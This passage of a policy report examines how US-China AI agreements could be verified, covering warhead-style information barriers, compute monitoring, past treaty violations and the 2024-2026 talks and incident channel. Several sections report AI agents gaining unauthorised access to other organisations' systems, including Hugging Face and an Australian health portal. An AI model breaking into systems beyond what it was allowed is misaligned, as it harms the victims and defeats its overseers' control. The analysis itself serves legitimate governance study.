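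A device that checks only type and mass could mistake a lump of plutonium for a warhead. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) therefore proposed comparing each warhead with one that both sides accept as genuine, in a way that reveals nothing except whether they match. Marbles show how this works. Suppose the owner has two closed cups and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing that the number is 37:

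1. The owner secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets.
2. The inspector decides which cup goes with which bucket, and the owner pours them in.
3. The inspector counts the marbles in each bucket and finds 100 in both.

The inspector counts 100 whatever the secret number is, so the count doesn't reveal it. An owner who cheats by putting 37 marbles in one cup and 30 in the other could prepare buckets of 63 and 70. But the inspector has an even chance of pairing each bucket with the wrong cup and counting 107 and 93. Each repetition with freshly prepared buckets halves the cheater's chance of escaping detection, so five rounds have about a 97 per cent chance of exposing the fraud.

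In the real version, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead, and detectors behind it count those that get through. The owner loads the detectors in advance with the opposite of the expected pattern, as with the 63 marbles. If the warhead matches, every detector reaches about the same total and the inspector sees a blank image. Researchers tested the idea in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes. The method still requires one warhead known to be genuine, which the inspector might choose at random from a missile on active duty. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

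The isolated checking machines that Cankaya proposes for data centres are information barriers, since they examine secret data and release only a verdict. Comparing models is easier than comparing warheads because inspectors can check whether two files are identical by comparing their digital fingerprints, without neutrons or detectors. This helps enforce rules about identity, such as a requirement that a company run the model that was approved, but it doesn't help inspectors decide whether a new model is dangerous.

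### Where chips stop resembling weapons material

Chips and fissile material are both scarce, countable and hard to make, and a state needs a lot of either to do something dangerous. But most of the differences between them make AI harder to inspect.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and discuss three differences between inspecting weapons and inspecting AI. First, the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors have to judge capabilities as well as detect substances. Second, AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. Third, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000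 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

The salary gap may be the easiest of these to close. Even at $1 million each, 200 inspectors would cost $200 million a year, small beside the hundreds of billions that companies spend on data centres. Civilian use is a bigger problem because of its scale. Nuclear inspectors deal with about 1,300 locations and a specialised industry, while AI chips serve hundreds of millions of people. A government that stopped a suspicious cluster might also shut down a hospital's software.

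Unlike nuclear material, AI models can be copied. Recovering stolen plutonium takes it away from the thief, but a forbidden model may survive on another drive after inspectors delete it. Accounting can therefore control the chips that produce a model but not the finished model, so an AI agreement depends more than a nuclear one on catching violations early.

### Inspections that need no accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation to deal with some of these problems. A global monitoring network would continuously collect data from electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, and readings that owners volunteer. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and other sites when something looked wrong. An unusual pattern in the data would also trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. They include the automatic trigger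 because states have not challenged violators protected by a great power.

The database gives the proposal partial support. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly, and these inspectorates were much more common in treaties with many members. But 95 per cent of two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors, and all ten clauses that protect satellites and similar national means of monitoring come from two-party treaties. An agreement between only the United States and China would therefore have more precedent for using their own inspectors than for using a neutral organisation.

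An automatic trigger would solve the problem that has kept challenge inspections unused. A refusal would also be more revealing, since the host could not dismiss the request as a rival's propaganda. However, the proposal doesn't say how unusual a pattern must be to trigger an inspection, and a low threshold could cause many false alarms. If the network covered 1,000 sites and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per day, there would be about 365 unnecessary inspections a year, more than the OPCW's entire industry inspection programme. Simpler checks, such as recomputing part of the site's record, would have to come first. The suspected state would also supply much of the data and could withhold whatever would set off the alarm. A great power could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

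### What happened when states were caught

| Case | Evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Anthrax leak in 1979, defector in 1989 | Russia admitted the programme in 1992 but later stopped foreign visits |
| Soviet radar that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | American satellite images in 1983 | Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | Inspections in 1991, after a war | UN inspectors dismantled it |
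| North Korean plutonium | IAEA samples in 1992 | A 1994 deal froze production, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Russian missile under the INF Treaty | American intelligence by 2013 | The United States left the treaty in 2019 |
| Undeclared Iranian nuclear sites | IAEA samples from 2019 and 2020 | The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day |

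The table cannot include violations that inspections deterred, so it probably understates how useful verification was. It does show that governments took years to respond decisively after the first evidence, except in the case of Iraq, which had just lost a war. In North Korea the inspectors did their job, but governments could not agree on how to stop the programme.

Such delays were tolerable when violations developed slowly. The dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk lasted six years, but it ended with the radar's removal before it had ever been used. A forbidden training run would not leave that much time to respond. Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that asks the Executive Council to clarify a suspicion may have to wait 60 days before taking an unresolved, non-urgent case to a special meeting of all members. In that time, a cluster of 1,000 H100s could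 reach the MIRI draft's limit twice.

The parties to an AI agreement would have to decide in advance how to respond first to suspected cheating. They could require a cluster that fails a check to stop within hours and stay off until a recomputation or a site visit explains the result. Most alarms will be false, so the pause has to be cheap and easy to reverse. At $2 per H100-hour, stopping 100,000 H100s for two days would cost about $10 million. That is affordable once or twice a year, but a rival could abuse the rule to slow a competitor, so the agreement would need to limit pauses or compensate for mistaken ones.

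A state could also leave the agreement openly. The test-ban treaty requires six months' notice, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026). A similar notice period would give the other side time to prepare, as long as the taps and inspectors stayed in place until the last day.

Force is a poor substitute for an agreed response. Between 13 and 24 June 2025 Israel attacked several of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran as soon as the attacks began (IAEA 2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but had still not regained full access (IAEA 2025). The attackers had damaged the programme but lost much of their information about what remained. An attack on a data centre could have the same effect, and it would not destroy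 a model that someone had already copied elsewhere.

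## How far have governments gone, and what holds them back?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also promised joint safeguards but have not published any details. None of their known agreements on AI provides for inspections. Each government suspects that limits would help the other more, and neither has an agency with both the expertise and the authority to carry out technical work.

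### The talks of 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi authorised talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in 2023, and their officials held them in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls. In public, the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement, cooperation project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

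In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise would still let either side use AI to analyse warning data, for example, so the Los Angeles Times's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control seems too broad. The statement also included no way to check compliance.

The Geneva dialogue lapsed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue it but that they did not seem very interested.

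### The summits of 2026

The Trump administration changed its mind after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, and on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman discussed AI cooperation at a briefing. Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments. Washington did not issue a matching statement at the time.

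The White House listed the results of Xi's late September visit to Washington in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its wording on AI. The two countries set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Super intelligence, or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue isn't limited to machines smarter than people.

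In his speech of 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models and for keeping human judgement in control of the technology. The public accounts of the meeting that followed do not show whether they did.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

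The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting.

A June 2026 report that the two countries had agreed on a "Geneva framework" with joint red teaming remains unconfirmed, and later accounts make such an agreement unlikely. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written after a US executive order that June, still calls the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Asia Times (2026) relays a 21 July Reuters report that describes official AI talks as a plan.

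### Two accounts of the promise on military AI

Bessent announced what could be the broadest commitment so far. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff (2026) compares this with the version from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

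The two versions are compatible, but Beijing has not publicly confirmed the American one. Even if it did, the governments would still have to decide what counts as human involvement. A commander might approve a whole operation in advance or confirm each strike separately, and either could satisfy Bessent's wording.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Most methods designed for data centres would be of little use, because they can identify the program a chip ran but not whether an officer thought about its advice before approving it. Armed forces would also be very reluctant to let a rival see the records of their command posts.

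### The commitments by type of measure

| Measure | What the two governments have announced | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute monitoring | No known agreement | Any shared register, limit or inspection |
| Joint red teaming | An expected exchange of testing practices | Common tests and access to each other's models |
| Shared safeguards | An incident channel and unspecified "joint guardrails" | Rules for the channel and the content of the guardrails |
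| Human control of weapons | The 2024 nuclear statement and Bessent's broader version | Definitions and a way to check compliance |

The two governments have made the most progress on the forms of cooperation that require them to reveal the least. They can exchange testing practices without discussing any particular model, and they can decide after an incident how much to disclose. Compute monitoring would require each side to expose its data centres before anything had gone wrong. The MIRI draft treaty, which includes registers and inspectors, goes far beyond anything the two governments have discussed in public.

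### How an incident channel would have to work

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists what the new channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, listed most of the requirements.

The American and Chinese governments first need domestic reporting duties, because they cannot share what their own companies have not told them. China already had some such duties in early 2025, but the American approach looks looser. Before the September summit, the US government floated the idea of asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to a Reuters report cited in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

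The governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a similar Chinese company, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it produces more reports and exposes more about each side's AI.

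The same incident shows why governments must also be able to use the channel to ask questions. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only nine days after the attack began, so a duty to report one's own AI would not have produced an earlier warning. If the victim's government could ask "Is this yours?" as soon as it noticed the attack, the other government could start checking its laboratories several days earlier.

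Triolo also expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. These staff would have to understand log files and know whom to call at each developer. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

The last requirement is *protection of sensitive details*, and Triolo thinks the channel's durability would depend on it. A state that reports a break-in reveals a weakness in its own networks, and one that admits responsibility may face claims for damages. An initial notice could give the time of the incident, the systems affected and whether the agent was still running, but leave out technical details of the flaw.

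The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. In a November speech, Bessent added only that the channel would be direct and would deal with serious incidents.

The channel will be more useful for accidents than for attacks. Sisson distinguishes unexpected behaviour during AI research from the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, and no government is likely to report its own secret operation. A government might still use the channel to deny responsibility, but the other side would have little reason to believe it. A line between Washington and Beijing also wouldn't directly help victims in other countries. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals.

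### Washington's reasons for holding back

American officials want to keep their country's lead. Before the May summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they regarded AI as a winner-take-all race. Trump still talked that way after Shenzhen, saying "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

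Bessent gave a different reason on 8 September, saying "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." Verification could answer that objection, but it would not persuade someone who wants to win the race even if China agreed to slow down. Both views exist within the administration, so it is hard to tell how much American policy would change if monitoring technology improved.

Past agreements add to the reluctance because many in Washington believe that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a cybersecurity deal under President Obama put American companies at a disadvantage. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts China's claims that it has little interest in AI as capable as humans. He thinks China has fallen behind because it lacks computing power. Some fear that Beijing will use its weaker position to obtain concessions.

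The administration is also wary of global rules. At a G20 meeting in early September, it introduced the Carolina Principles, which would reserve new regulation for new kinds of problem. China prefers to work through the United Nations and its own World AI Cooperation Organization. A bilateral deal would let Washington avoid both bodies, but it would not bind other countries with large data centres.

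### Beijing's reasons for holding back

Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The suspicion has a reasonable basis, because the effect of a limit depends on its form. If both countries froze their computing power at present levels, the United States would keep its lead, whereas a common ceiling on training runs would restrict the United States first and let China catch up. China would therefore want to know which kind of limit the United States meant before discussing inspections.

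In late August or early September, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as a signal from the government. It set two conditions for talks: the United States should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and show that any rules bind its own companies equally. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States has mostly met the second condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from 2028. That seems generous, because the federal framework for reviewing models is secret, and a foreign government can hardly tell whether a secret rule is being applied.

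Export controls make the first condition very difficult. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese organisations had been able to rent such chips in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures.

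To apply the rule, cloud companies will presumably have to know who is using their chips. An agreement on compute would need similar records, but under this rule only one side would have them. The rule may also encourage China to make more of its own chips, as the allegations about backdoors in Nvidia's H20 did in 2025. TechRadar quotes Bessent as saying that China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tries to build its own supply. If Chinese data centres switch to domestic chips, American manufacturers' sales records will reveal less about them.

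American policy on chips could still change. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump says he wants to sell only older chips, although he recognises that China will otherwise make its own. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who shared Lutnick's view, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November.

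Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, would loosen U.S. chip export controls in exchange for a safety pact with China. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports his argument that the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI, so they should be open to negotiation. But the United States would struggle to take back chips it had already sold if China broke the pact. The trade would be safer if inspectors could track the chips after delivery.

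### The case for going further

In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. It warns that AI development may accelerate until people can no longer understand or control the systems it produces. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

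The signatories know the technology well, but the letter does not define the mechanism. That is a large gap, because automated AI research might need only a small group of chips, which would make it harder to detect than a large training run. Anthropic has since called for a "verifiable" industry-wide mechanism. Both companies paused some training after their models broke into other organisations' systems, but largely resumed it once they had strengthened their safeguards.

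A Center for American Progress paper on pacing, written before the September summit, recommended five results for the talks. The governments have agreed to one, a channel for urgent warnings, and the Super Intelligence Dialogue roughly matches another, a regular working group. They have not published a definition of a "genuine security threat" or promised to publish their research on controlling AI, and the presidents have not issued the recommended joint statement on losing control of AI. The paper also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. This is the clearest public sign of Chinese interest in joint red teaming, and American negotiators could at least ask what it means.

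The think tank argues that talks need shared fear more than trust. It suspects that the Communist Party worries most about an American company releasing a dangerous model too quickly, which could cause chaos in China and threaten the party's rule. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's guess. Such a fear would give Beijing a reason to want information about American models, but not necessarily to accept limits on Chinese ones.

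Prominent Chinese figures also support cooperation. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for joint work on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for a return to official talks a month earlier. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) consider the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, is warier of American motives and thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, which is close to what Trump and Bessent say.

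Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. In his view, China is near enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any deal. He still thinks talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

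Events since September have not disproved him. Trump's guardrails and Bessent's statement on military AI would go further than the September results if the governments wrote them down, but neither yet requires anyone to do anything specific.

### Who would do the technical work?

Even if both presidents wanted to cooperate, they would need officials who can test a model and act on the result. The Asia Society briefing describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to evaluate advanced models have little power over them and the agencies with power often lack that knowledge.

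| Task | Possible American body | Possible Chinese body | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks | Treasury | Finance ministry | Neither specialises in AI |
| Testing models | CAISI, Energy Department laboratories | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes | Little authority over developers |
| Handling incidents | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | Cyberspace Administration and its technical partners | Overlapping responsibilities |
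| Monitoring chips | Commerce Department | National Development and Reform Commission | Their main work is export control and industrial planning |

The first row is based on a Chinese proposal for talks led by Bessent and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min. Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* reports that expectations were low because neither ministry specialises in AI. Neither government has assigned the tasks in the other rows, so those entries are informed guesses based on what the agencies do now.

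CAISI has more experience testing models than any other part of the US government, including joint tests with allied institutes. But its agreements with companies are voluntary, and it cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for now. A Chinese delegation might reasonably wonder whether CAISI's promises would last.

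The June executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. Whether the order covers a model depends on a classified test of the model's hacking ability, so American officials cannot easily tell their Chinese counterparts what level of ability worries them. Yet a shared threshold would be one of the most useful results of an exchange on testing.

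China's expertise is also scattered. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which often appears abroad as CAISI's counterpart, is a network of institutions that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make cooperation awkward. The foreign ministry speaks for China on AI but can't direct the regulators, planners and security services that would have to carry out an agreement.

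China and the United States have some existing work to build on. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a 2025 standards document, grades risks and covers weapons misuse and loss of control. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024 and helped develop a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. The Asia Society briefing suggests that biological and nuclear misuse may be easier to cooperate on than hacking, because neither country wants such knowledge to reach others. The test questions would still be too sensitive to exchange, but the department and Anthropic already share the method behind the nuclear filter with other American developers, and a general version might be suitable to share with China.

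MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each delegation include both senior officials and technical experts, a lesson they draw from Geneva. Such a group would be easy to assemble for a meeting but harder to keep in contact for years. The Asia Society expects that building lasting technical channels with political oversight will take at least one or two years. Trump has about two years left in office, and the Geneva channel did not survive the last change of president.
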